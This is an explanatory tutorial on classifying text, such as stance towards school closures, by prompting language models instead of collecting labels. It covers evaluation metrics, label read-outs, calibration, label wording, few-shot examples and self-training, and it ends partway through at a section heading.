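# Classifying text by prompting a language model instead of collecting labels, and what it means if the model has already seen the labelled data

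## What labelled data is for, and what replaces it

Text classification means sorting texts into categories fixed in advance: news stories by subject, customer messages by request, reviews by whether the buyer was pleased. For decades the usual way to automate it was to have people sort part of the collection by hand and then fit a statistical model to their decisions. The obstacle is the hand-sorting, which Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) describe in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* as costly, slow and inconsistent between annotators. It costs even more when only experts can do it.

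A pretrained language model appears to make it possible to classify posts without labelling any first. It has learned from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). When a prompt contains a post followed by a question about the writer's opinion, the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers serve as a classification.

### The running example

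Suppose a researcher has collected social-media posts from an epidemic and wants to know whether the writer of each post supports closing schools, opposes it, or is neutral. This task is called stance detection, and real datasets resemble this example. *Stanceformer* (2024), a paper on a stance detection model, uses a set of Covid-19 tweets labelled "favor", "against" or "none", and the policies covered include school closures.

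Stance differs from mood because it is a position towards a particular target. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. The label also depends on how the target is worded. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) paraphrase a tweet from the stance dataset EZ-STANCE whose writer asks what became of herd immunity and whether everyone should now hide under the bed. The tweet is labelled "favor" because the target is the statement that people should not have to stay indoors. If the target were "stay-at-home orders", the same tweet would be against them.

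In stance classification, the label "neutral" is ambiguous. A stance prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) defines it to include texts that never discuss the policy, discuss it without a clear position, or balance conflicting positions. Another team might count some of these texts differently, such as by treating a shared headline like "Doctors call for schools to close" as support. A rule that annotators follow but that the label's name doesn't state is called an annotation convention.

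Some labelling conventions are odd. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) introduced VAST, a dataset built from readers' comments on the *New York Times* website. Annotators supplied only 350 neutral examples, so Allaway and McKeown made most of the neutral class by pairing comments with unrelated topics. For example, a comment about looking up one's health problems online is labelled neutral towards "home schoolers". "Neutral" in VAST therefore usually means that the comment is unrelated to the topic, not that the commenter sees both sides.

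### Three uses of gold labels

A gold label is the category that human annotators gave a text, which the researcher treats as the correct answer. In VAST, three crowd workers judged each pair of comment and topic on a five-point scale. Allaway and McKeown reduced the scale to three categories and used the majority vote as the gold label. The workers agreed 75% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.427.

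Allaway and McKeown divided their examples into 13,477 for training, 2,062 for development and 3,006 for testing, which are the three uses of gold labels. A researcher uses the training labels to fit the classifier's parameters. The development labels help the researcher decide how long to train, which settings to keep and which of two designs is better. The researcher then uses the test labels to measure how well the chosen version performs.

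Prompting a language model removes the first use of labels but not the other two. A researcher might write ten different instructions for the school-closure task, try each on posts with gold labels, and keep the best. The labels have then shaped the result, even though no parameter has changed. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that much of the early work on prompting had done this. They called it "tuned" few-shot learning and argued that the fair comparison was with a classifier trained on all the labels involved, including those used to choose the prompt.

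They also measured how much the extra labels helped. On a fact-retrieval benchmark, they tested nine language models with up to 16 candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. The prompts they picked using only five labelled examples scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones, which they identified with held-out labels. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) replied that a method can do well without development labels if it combines several prompts instead of relying on one. Their own method, PET, came close to non-expert humans on 7 of 11 realistic tasks. So the second use of labels is avoidable, though avoiding it takes deliberate effort. These results come from models much weaker than today's, and the penalty for a badly chosen prompt may well be different now.

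Using the same labels to choose an instruction and to measure its accuracy also tends to inflate the measured accuracy, a statistical problem that Fang and colleagues call the winner's curse. Suppose each of the ten instructions would be right on 80% of posts in the long run. On a sample of 100 posts, luck typically moves each score up or down by about 4 points. If the instructions made their mistakes independently, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average, despite being no better than the rest. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. Fang and colleagues advise splitting the gold labels into separate portions for exploring prompts, selecting one, and running the final evaluation.

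The third use is the hardest to give up, because there is no score to report without gold labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) relied on gold labels less than most in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They trained language models on labels the models had produced, and adjusted one setting of the procedure according to how fast it ran, without using validation data. They still needed 1,000 claims with gold labels to find out whether the procedure had worked on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A small human-labelled sample can be enough for this purpose.

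### Four ways to build a classifier

A *trained classifier* is a model whose parameters are fitted to labelled examples of the task. Researchers usually start with a modest pretrained model, such as the 355-million-parameter RoBERTa-large, and continue training it on the labelled posts. The classifier learns the categories, including their conventions, from these examples rather than from the written definitions of "for", "against" and "neutral", which are for the annotators. The number of examples it needs varies a good deal. VAST has more than 13,000, while Šuppa and Kopčan trained classifiers on 500, with several hundred more for validation.

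*Zero-shot classification* prompts a model with an instruction and the names or definitions of the labels, but no labelled examples. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) follows a typical protocol, in which the model's weights stay frozen and it receives each text with the candidate labels. The model may be a general chat model, which writes out its answer, or a typed decision model. Typed decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev, are a recent kind of service that takes an input and a typed question and returns a probability for each option.

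In stance detection, "zero-shot" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. Allaway and McKeown used it to mean that the classifier was tested on new topics after training on thousands of labelled comments about other topics. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) and EZ-STANCE still use the word this way. By the definition above, such a system is a trained classifier applied to an unfamiliar policy. "Zero-shot stance detection" in a title can have either meaning, so it is worth checking which one applies.

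In *few-shot classification* the researcher adds a few labelled examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. The PET paper also calls its method few-shot learning, but PET updates the model on its few examples, which makes it a trained classifier with a very small training set.

*Self-training* means training a model on labels that it or another model predicted for unlabelled texts. These predicted labels are called pseudo-labels. For the school closures, the researcher might prompt a model to label 5,000 posts, then train on its answers as if they were gold labels. The method needs unlabelled posts, which are usually easy to get, and some way of getting the first labels. Wen and colleagues started with a few labels assigned at random and had the model revise and extend them.

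| Approach | Gold labels to build it | Unlabelled texts | Label definitions | Weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Hundreds to many thousands | Not needed | For the annotators | Yes |
| Zero-shot classification | None | Not needed | Names or definitions in the prompt | No |
| Few-shot classification | A handful, in the prompt | Not needed | Names or definitions in the prompt | No |
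| Self-training | None, or a few to start from | Hundreds or more | Usually in the prompt that produces the first labels | Yes |

The second column leaves out any labels the researcher uses to choose a version or measure it. These can outnumber the labels in the table.

### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier gets right. If annotators marked 70 of 100 posts about closing schools as neutral, 18 as for and 12 as against, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 0.70, though it could not tell a supporter from an opponent. The accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer is called the majority baseline. An accuracy of 0.74 would be poor on these posts but respectable on posts divided evenly between the three categories.

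Macro-F1 is harder to earn in this way. It looks at one class at a time. For the class "for", precision is the share of the posts the classifier called "for" that really are, and recall is the share of the real ones that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the posts that the classifier correctly put in the class, FP those it put there wrongly, and FN those it missed. The classifier that always answers "neutral" has 70 true positives for that class, 30 false positives and no misses, so its F1 there is 140/170, or 0.82. For the other two classes it has no true positives and scores 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes: (0.82 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.27.

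If there are K classes and the largest contains a share p of the texts, giving every text the same label yields a macro-F1 of at most 2p / (K(1 + p)), which never exceeds 1/K. So a macro-F1 above 1/3 on a three-way stance task cannot come from repeating one label.

Now compare a classifier that gets the same number of posts right but makes an effort with the rare classes:

| Gold label | Posts | Answered neutral | Answered for | Answered against | F1 |
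|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.79 |
| For | 18 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Against | 12 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.50 |

Its accuracy is again 0.70, but its macro-F1 is 0.62. The two measures can also rank real systems differently. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* reports that on NEU-ESC, a Vietnamese dataset, GLiNER had the highest accuracy (62.3%) and Jev had the highest macro-F1 (37.3%).

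Macro-F1 also has weaknesses. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that two formulas share the name. It recommends the one used here, which averages the F1 scores of the separate classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines the two averages. For the classifier in the table, the second formula gives 0.64, a trivial difference, but on unbalanced data it can give a heavily biased classifier too high a score. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), macro-F1 also depends on how common each class is, because precision does. The same classifier may therefore score differently on next month's posts only because the mix of opinions has changed.

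Both measures treat all mistakes alike. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) illustrates this limitation with ratings of health, where predicting "very good" for someone in very poor health counts as no worse than predicting "poor". In the school-closure task, classifying a supporter as an opponent counts the same as classifying one as neutral, although the first mistake would distort an estimate of public opinion far more.

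On the EZ-STANCE test set of 7,666 tweet-target pairs, Šuppa and Kopčan report a macro-F1 of 81.2 (out of 100) for the trained classifier and 60.7 for Jev with a zero-shot prompt, both far above what a constant answer could reach. They attribute part of Jev's shortfall to the neutral class, whose name does not convey the annotators' rule.

### What "no labels used" leaves open

When an experimenter reports using no labels, the model may still have seen labels in training. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 public datasets, defines zero-shot as using no labelled examples from the benchmark's tasks to train or choose a model, but warns that some models' pretraining text may include the datasets, since developers often document that text only in part. Wen and colleagues copied a dataset into a new file without its labels and reran their method, which is a good check on their own code.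 They could not inspect the Llama models' training text, though they give reasons to think contamination unlikely. Šuppa and Kopčan note that the training data of Jev and its competitors are not public, and they did not test for contamination. A model may have seen the test posts alone, the posts with their gold labels, or other labelled examples of the same task. Developers also openly use a great deal of human supervision to train chat models. Wen and colleagues cite nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgments for the Llama 2 chat models. If a bare prompt sorts the school-closure posts well, the model may be applying the definitions in the prompt, or it may be drawing on gold labels that someone else paid to collect.

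## Getting labels from a prompt, with no examples or a few

A language model produces probabilities for tokens, but the researcher wants one of three stances. A read-out is the procedure that turns the model's output into one of the permitted labels. The same model can score quite differently depending on which of several read-outs the researcher uses.

### Reading out a label

The most direct method scores the label words. The prompt contains the post and ends with something like "The writer's position on closing schools is". A program looks up the probability that the model gives each permitted label as the next words, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1.

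Labels of unequal length complicate this. The probability of a label made of several tokens is a product, so it shrinks with every token. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, use a standard remedy, which averages the log-probabilities over the n tokens of the label:

score(label) = (1/n) × log P(label | prompt).

Suppose "support" is one token with probability 0.40, while "oppose" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.35 and 0.95. Multiplying each label's token probabilities gives 0.40 and 0.33, so the answer is "support". Averaging the log probabilities instead is the same as taking the square root of the second product, which gives 0.58, so the answer becomes "oppose". A common shortcut is to compare only the first token on which the labels differ. In experiments by Azizi and colleagues, the shortcut and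 the average agreed within the margin of error, but it is worth checking whether they still agree when labels are long or begin alike.

Some hosted models don't expose token probabilities. The researcher can still match the model's written answer to a label, which gives a decision but no probability. Free replies can be awkward to match. For a score from 0 to 2, Fang and colleagues mention replies such as "two" and "this conversation scores a 2". They recommend structured output, a setting that forces the reply into a format the researcher specifies, such as a single integer in that range. If the format also has a field for reasoning, the reasoning can affect the label only if it comes before it, because the model writes from left to right. The sample code in their guide puts the score first.

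The choice between scoring and generating can affect accuracy a good deal. Azizi and colleagues built PolicyBench, a set of artificial customer-support tickets in which the rule for escalating a ticket appears only in the written definition of the option. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,100 tickets. It was right on 78.9% of them when they scored the option names "escalate" and "hold", and on 93.0% when they let it write its answer. However, generation did slightly worse than scoring when the option names contradicted their definitions.

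Another approach uses an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To classify a post, the researcher pairs it with one sentence per label, such as "The writer of this post supports closing schools", and picks the label whose sentence gets the highest entailment score. The neutral label needs its own sentence because the model's "neither" means only that the post doesn't settle whether the sentence is true, and the writer may still have a position.

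A reranker works in much the same way but comes from web search, where it rescores documents by their relevance to a query. Here the post is the query and the label descriptions are the documents. Both kinds of model process the post together with each label, so the computation grows with the number of labels.

Embedding models avoid this by processing posts and label descriptions separately. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The researcher computes the vector for each label description only once, then gives each post the label whose vector makes the smallest angle with the post's vector.

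Typed decision models, such as Jev, are the newest option. In *Jev in the Wild*, Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) give Jev's release date as 15 September 2026 and report that they found 2,170 public software projects using it a week later, 184 of them for classification. Jev answers three types of question: Choice picks one of several options, Noul judges a yes-or-no statement, and Score places a text on a scale of described levels. The school-closure task would be a Choice question with three options, each with a short name and a definition.

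Jev's internals are not public, but those of two open imitations, LAYA and VON, are. Both insert a marker into the input for each option and compute a number z at each marker. The probability of option i is then

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all options and τ is a constant that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the options, which is why these models are fast and cheap.

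### How the families compare

Aarab ran 38 models on the 22 datasets of BTZSC, which cover sentiment, topic, intent and emotion. The datasets have 2 to 77 classes and average text lengths of 8 to 293 tokens. Aarab turned each label into a short description, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". The table gives macro-F1 for the best model of each family. The last row is for a pretrained encoder with no training in matching texts with descriptions.

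| Family | Best model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Chat model, label scored | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding | GTE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Entailment | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Plain encoder | BERT-large | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

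The scores of the best models from the four families differ by at most 0.12, while each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.19 to 0.28 across datasets, so the task matters more than the family. The ranking seems fairly stable, since it correlated well (Kendall's tau of 0.69) with the ranking on eight classification tasks from another benchmark.

Some of the differences have little to do with the read-out, because the models also differ in size and training. Three Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters allow a closer comparison. The reranker scored 0.72, the chat model 0.66 and the embedding model 0.59. Size alone does not fully explain the scores either. Among small chat models, Qwen3-4B reached 0.65, while Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini both got 0.43. The 8-billion-parameter embedding model scored only 0.01 higher than the 0.6-billion version. Aarab concludes that embedding models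 offer the best balance of accuracy and speed.

The results in the table may not hold for the school-closure posts. None of the 22 datasets is about stance. Sentiment is the closest task, but the high scores there may not carry over, because a gloomy post can support a policy. Aarab also left out chat models above 12 billion parameters, so the table doesn't cover the large hosted models that many researchers would use. The chat models that were tested answered by next-token probability, and if the PolicyBench result is any guide, some would have done better by writing out their answers.

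### Correcting a bias towards certain labels

A model may favour a label regardless of what the post says. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found this in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, one version of GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to give a label more often when the label's name was more common in ordinary text (r = 0.67).

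Their correction, contextual calibration, measures the bias by replacing the post with an empty or meaningless text. The resulting probabilities can't reflect the content, because there is none. The researcher divides the probabilities for each real post by these probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1.

For example, suppose a model gives a post 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", and gives an empty input 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing the post's probabilities by those of the empty input gives 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for positive and 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for negative. These add up to 2.4, so the corrected probabilities are 0.33 and 0.67, and the answer changes to negative. With two labels, the procedure just moves the threshold for answering "positive", in this case from 0.5 to 0.75.

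With no examples in the prompt, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, a set of news stories in four topics, and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. On RTE, an entailment task, it did not change accuracy. The gain depends on the choice of empty input. For one sentiment prompt, calibration raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.

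These are old models, but the bias persists in some newer ones. On PolicyBench, Azizi and colleagues found that the same correction raised Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9% to 86.3% when the options had meaningful names, but lowered VON from 85.2% to exactly 50%, the level of guessing. VON compares the input with the definitions alone. The empty request still contains those definitions, so the division removed information that VON needed.

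The method has a further problem in stance detection, because it assumes that an empty text should get equal probabilities for all labels. That is reasonable for positive and negative, but if the definition of "neutral" covers posts that never discuss the policy, an empty post is neutral. A good model would give it, say, 0.8 for neutral and 0.1 for each of the others. Dividing by those numbers would lower the score for neutral by a factor of eight relative to each of the other labels, even though the model was right about the empty post. A researcher could calibrate only the balance between "for" and "against", or skip the correction, and should test either choice on development labels.

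### Choosing the label words

Stance datasets name their categories in many ways, such as pro and con, favour and against, or support and deny. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) measured how much the choice matters by collecting synonyms for the labels of nine stance datasets and running the same prompt with each set of words. For every dataset and each of three models, the best words scored more than 0.1 higher than the worst in macro-F1 (or a weighted F-score, on one dataset). On VAST, Llama 3.1 8B scored from 0.175 to 0.409 depending on the words, and 0.237 with the original ones (pro, con, neutral).

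Some of the bad results came from a model giving every text the same label. When the options for one set of tweets were "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" every time. On VAST, Flan-T5 did best with "confirm", "dispute" and "neither", possibly because "neither" describes VAST's many unrelated pairs of comment and topic better than "neutral" does. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

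Finding the best words in such a comparison requires gold labels, so the result is not zero-shot. Li and colleagues therefore propose LOADS, a method for choosing the words without labels. It uses kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from the rest. For each candidate set of words, LOADS runs the model on 100 unlabelled texts, computes the kurtosis of the activations in the last feed-forward layer as the model produces its answer, and averages it over the texts. It then picks the set with the lowest average, because low kurtosis tended to go with high scores in their experiments, although the correlations were modest and on a few datasets absent or reversed.

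With Llama 3, LOADS beat the original label words on test data for all nine stance datasets and two topic datasets. With the largest Flan-T5, it did worse than the original words on four of the eleven, by 0.14 on two of them. One of the four was AG News, which was in Flan-T5's training data. The model did best with the words it had been trained on, which Li and colleagues read as a sign of leaked data. LOADS needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most hosted models.

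Using longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", or changing the order of the options made little difference on average. However, reordering a good set of words occasionally lowered the score by more than 0.2.

### Whether the model uses the definitions

For the school-closure posts, the definitions have to include the annotation conventions. It isn't clear from the word "neutral" whether a shared headline counts, so a researcher would write that into the definition, though this only helps if the model uses it.

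Azizi and colleagues tested this by varying names and definitions separately on 833 items from three public datasets, covering sentiment and entailment. The table shows the accuracy of one LAYA model and of VON.

| What the request contained | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Class names and definitions | 0.849 | 0.851 |
| Class names only | 0.856 | 0.510 |
| Letters (A, B) and definitions | 0.797 | 0.851 |
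| Letters only | 0.569 | 0.510 |
| Another class's name, correct definition | 0.136 | 0.851 |

The row with letters shows that LAYA could use the definitions, but it hardly used them when it had a meaningful name. Deleting the definitions did not hurt its performance, and when a name contradicted its definition, LAYA followed the name.

The cause was one expression in the code. LAYA's input includes each option's name followed by its definition, while VON's includes only the definition. Without changing any weights, Azizi and colleagues removed the names from LAYA's input, and its accuracy with contradictory names rose from 0.136 to 0.807. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy fell from 0.851 to 0.228. Ordinary language models also lost accuracy when names and definitions conflicted, so the problem isn't limited to typed decision models.

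They didn't test Jev, but they cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which renaming the options changed Jev's answers. Anyone can check a hosted model in the same way, without gold labels, by asking the same question twice with the same definitions but different option names and comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities differ, the names are affecting the answer.

The remedy depends on whether the label names convey the rule or only the definitions do. On PolicyBench, where only the definitions contain it, renaming "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised LAYA's accuracy from 74.2% to 89.3%. Telling the model to ignore the names raised it by only 1.4 points. On the three public datasets, where the names are informative, replacing them with letters lowered accuracy by 5 points. Stance falls between these cases, because "for" and "against" are informative names and "neutral" is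 a poor one. Renaming "neutral" to "no stated position", or whatever phrase fits the convention, may be enough.

The wording of yes-or-no questions needs care too. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of such questions, the typed models returned nearly the same probabilities, so almost all their right answers became wrong and vice versa. VON's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%. A researcher should ask whether the writer supports closing schools, not whether it is false that the writer does.

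Definitions describe one label at a time, but many mistakes happen between two similar labels. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds rules for telling such pairs apart. A large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first writes a definition and search keywords for every label, along with boundary rules for labels that are easy to confuse. It is given the label names and a description of the task, but no labelled text. For each text, a search then finds the 15 most likely labels and up to five relevant boundary rules, and a small model chooses among those labels.

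They tested the method on BANKING77, a set of customer messages to a bank that annotators sorted into 77 types of request. The table lists the accuracy of two small models and the number of labelled texts available to each method.

| What the prompt contained | Labelled texts available | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names | 0 | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| Names and definitions | 0 | 73.0% | 65.9% |
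| One labelled example per label | 77 | 74.8% | 71.6% |
| Labelled examples similar to the message | 10,003 | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Definitions of the 15 likeliest labels | 0 | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| The same, with boundary rules | 0 | 77.5% | 73.4% |

Boundary rules added 5.7 points for the weaker model but only 0.4 for the stronger one. The stronger model did slightly worse with five randomly picked rules than with none. The search also limits how many messages can be labelled correctly, because the right label was missing from the 15 candidates for about 3% of them.

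GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it classified the messages itself, with an accuracy of 86.0%. This cost $4.11 per thousand messages. The small model cost $0.06 per thousand, plus a one-time $3.40 for writing the definitions and rules, so it becomes cheaper after about 840 messages. But classifying 3,000 posts with the large model would cost only about $12, so the extra work of setting up the small model is hard to justify at that scale.

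A large model also cannot work out an annotation convention from the label names. It might write a sensible rule for separating neutral posts from supportive ones and still label headlines differently from the annotators. If a codebook exists, the researcher should take the rules from it.

### Adding a few examples

Labelled examples in the prompt can also convey what the class names leave out. The prompt writer then has to choose which examples to include, how many of each class, and in what order.

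In GPT-3's day these choices could greatly affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. They traced much of this variation to the model's bias towards the most frequent label in the prompt and towards labels near the end. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. A single example could be worse than none, because the model tended to repeat that example's label. On DBPedia, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

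Contextual calibration reduces these effects because it runs the empty input through the same prompt, including the examples. The researcher can also include the same number of examples from each class, mix the classes, and repeat the run with several orders. If the answers change with the order, taking the most common one is safer than relying on the first order. It is unclear how much these effects persist in current models, but they are easy to test for.

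If 70% of the posts are neutral, a prompt with two examples of each stance may lead the model to label too many posts as supportive or opposed. With examples in the true proportions, the model may assign those rarer labels too seldom. A researcher who reports macro-F1 will probably prefer balanced examples.

Examples in a prompt show the model the form of the answer, the permitted labels, the kind of text to expect, and which label belongs to which text. Only the last requires the labels to be right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The models they tested date from 2022 or earlier, and current models may not behave the same way.

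A researcher can easily repeat the experiment on development posts by shuffling the labels among the examples and running the prompt again. If the score barely drops, the examples were supplying little more than the format, and the model was getting the meaning of the labels from their names, their definitions or its training. The model must already have been able to do the task, and it could have learned to from labelled examples in its training data. If the score drops sharply, the model was using the labels in the prompt.

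Correct labels on the examples should matter most for annotation conventions, which a model can't guess from the label names. For instance, one shared headline labelled "neutral" shows the model how to classify such posts. With only a few examples, it makes sense to choose borderline cases like this over posts that any reader would classify correctly. Fang and colleagues likewise find examples especially useful for categories with fine distinctions.

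The results on BANKING77 suggest that examples still help small models of 2026. One example per label raised Qwen3.5-4B from 68.8% to 74.8%, while written definitions, which require no labelled text, raised it to 73.0%. Prompts with examples were also much longer, averaging about 4,700 tokens over three datasets, compared with 2,700 for definitions. With the weaker Ministral, examples had a clearer advantage, of nearly 6 points. A researcher without labelled examples can have a model label some texts and put those in the prompt, a form of pseudo-labelling.

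### Labels that enter through the choice of prompt

In the BANKING77 table's row for similar examples, each prompt contained only a few labelled messages, but a search chose them from a training set of 10,003 messages, all of which had to be labelled first. A method can therefore need many more labels than its prompts contain.

Choosing a prompt by its score has the same effect. If a researcher puts eight examples in the prompt and uses 500 labelled posts to choose between versions of the prompt, the result depends on 508 labels. Perez and colleagues objected to this "tuned" few-shot learning.

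When they used five examples to choose the prompt instead, one of their methods was cross-validation. The researcher hides one of the five, prompts the model with the other four, checks the probability it gives to the hidden answer, and repeats this for each example. The researcher then picks the prompt with the best average. Five examples were too few to rank a dozen prompts well, and this method closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, the chosen prompt had about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt, barely better than a coin toss. With the largest GPT-3, the method picked the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for a random choice.

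Labels can shape a prompt even without a formal search. Fang and colleagues used a model to rate how specific students' goals were. On ten conversations, its agreement with the experts was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.222). They read the disagreements and noticed that the model was giving credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which the experts didn't count. After they rewrote the prompt several times, alpha reached 0.894. This is good practice, and they advise doing it on labelled texts set aside for the purpose. But every correction put information from the experts' labels into the prompt, so the final version is zero-shot only in the sense that it contains no examples.

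Researchers who copy a prompt from a paper indirectly use any labels its writers used to tune it, and choosing a model from a leaderboard also uses labels indirectly. If a researcher picks Qwen3-Reranker-8B because it came first on BTZSC, and then reports its score on AG News, the choice of model depended partly on the AG News labels, because AG News is one of the 22 datasets in BTZSC. The effect of one dataset among 22 is probably small. It would be larger if the researcher had compared all 38 models on AG News alone.

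Tuning the prompt on other datasets is more defensible because it doesn't use the target task's labels. Perez and colleagues still treat this as a separate setting, because the method has used labelled data from related tasks. Anyone reporting results from this method should disclose that it used such data.

Using labels to choose a prompt is still sensible for someone who has 500 of them and needs the posts classified well. But it weakens the claim that no labels were needed.

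### What to fix before looking at the test labels

A researcher can still make most of these decisions freely on development data, but should finalize them before anyone computes a score on the test set. A dated file is enough to record them.

1. The task: the exact wording of the target, the definition of each label, and the treatment of borderline cases such as shared headlines, sarcasm and posts that never mention schools.
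2. The model: its name and version, the date of the run, and the settings. Fang and colleagues suggest a temperature of 0, which makes the model pick its most probable continuation, and a fixed random seed. They warn that small differences between runs may remain.
3. The read-out: whether the program scores labels or parses a reply, how it handles labels of different lengths, and what happens to a reply that matches no label. Dropping such replies flatters the model, so it is better to count them as errors.
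4. The label names and their order, after checking whether renaming the options changes the answers.
5. The calibration, if any: the empty inputs, and whether "neutral" is exempt.
6. The examples: where they came from, how many there are of each class, and their order. None may come from the test set.
7. The rule for choosing a prompt: the list of candidates, the measure that decides between them, and the posts on which to compute it. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the labelled texts for trying out ideas, 40–60% for comparing a fixed list of prompts, and 20–30% for the final test.
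8. The measures to report, the majority baseline, and the score that would be good enough for the purpose.
9. The number of runs. If the answers vary, the report should give the average over all runs, and not the best one.
10. The total number of gold labels used so far, including those in the prompt, those used to compare prompts, and those the researcher read while revising the instruction.

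## Using unlabelled text: self-training on the model's own labels

Training a model on its own labels for the 5,000 posts about closing schools can help, even though those labels add no information about the correct ones, because the posts show which phrases tend to occur together. Suppose the model recognises some opponents by the phrase "keep schools open", and many of those posts also mention working parents. Training on them can teach the model to recognise opponents who mention working parents without using that phrase.

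### The basic loop

1. Label: prompt the model to label every unlabelled post, and record the probability of each label.
2. Select: keep the posts on which the model is most confident, or keep them all and give the confident ones more weight.
3. Train: fit a model to these posts and their pseudo-labels. It can be the same model or a smaller one.
4. Relabel: use the newly trained model to label all the posts again, and discard the old pseudo-labels.
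5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds fixed in advance, because without gold labels nothing shows when accuracy starts to fall.

Keeping only the model's most confident labels makes the training set smaller but more accurate. Suppose the model labels 1,000 posts and gets 80% right, so the full set contains 200 errors. If the 400 most confident labels are 95% correct, training on those alone includes only 20 errors. The other 600 labels are then only 70% correct, so leaving them out loses relatively little.

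The harm from the 20 errors depends on where they fall. Suppose the 400 posts consist of 280 neutral posts, 72 by supporters and 48 by opponents. If the errors are scattered, about 5% of each class has the wrong label, and the errors have little effect on the classifier because nothing in the text predicts them. But if all 20 are sarcastic posts by opponents that the model labelled neutral, 42% of the opponents' posts have the wrong label, and the classifier learns to label sarcastic opposition as neutral. In the next round it labels more such posts neutral, with greater confidence, and the selection step keeps them. The pseudo-labels are still 95% correct overall, so the problem is easy to miss.

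Another drawback of selection is that the most confident examples tend to be the easiest. Gera, Halfon and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Text Classification with Self-Training*, dealt with this by hiding the word in each text that was closest in meaning to its pseudo-label. If "thrilled" is hidden in a text labelled "joy", the model has to learn from the rest of the text. On ISEAR, a dataset with seven emotions, including guilt and shame, an entailment model based on BART had an accuracy of 56.0% before self-training, 48.0% after self-training without hiding words, and 65.3% after self-training with words hidden. Self-training without hiding words also lowered the accuracy of the other two models they tested on ISEAR. On some other datasets, hiding words lowered accuracy slightly, and a researcher without gold labels could not have told which datasets these were.

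Gera and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring labels, and took the same number of texts from each predicted class. Without this quota, the 400 most confidently labelled posts about schools might all be neutral. But the quota also brings in less confidently labelled posts from the rare classes, and more of those labels are probably wrong.

### Four systems from 2020 to 2024

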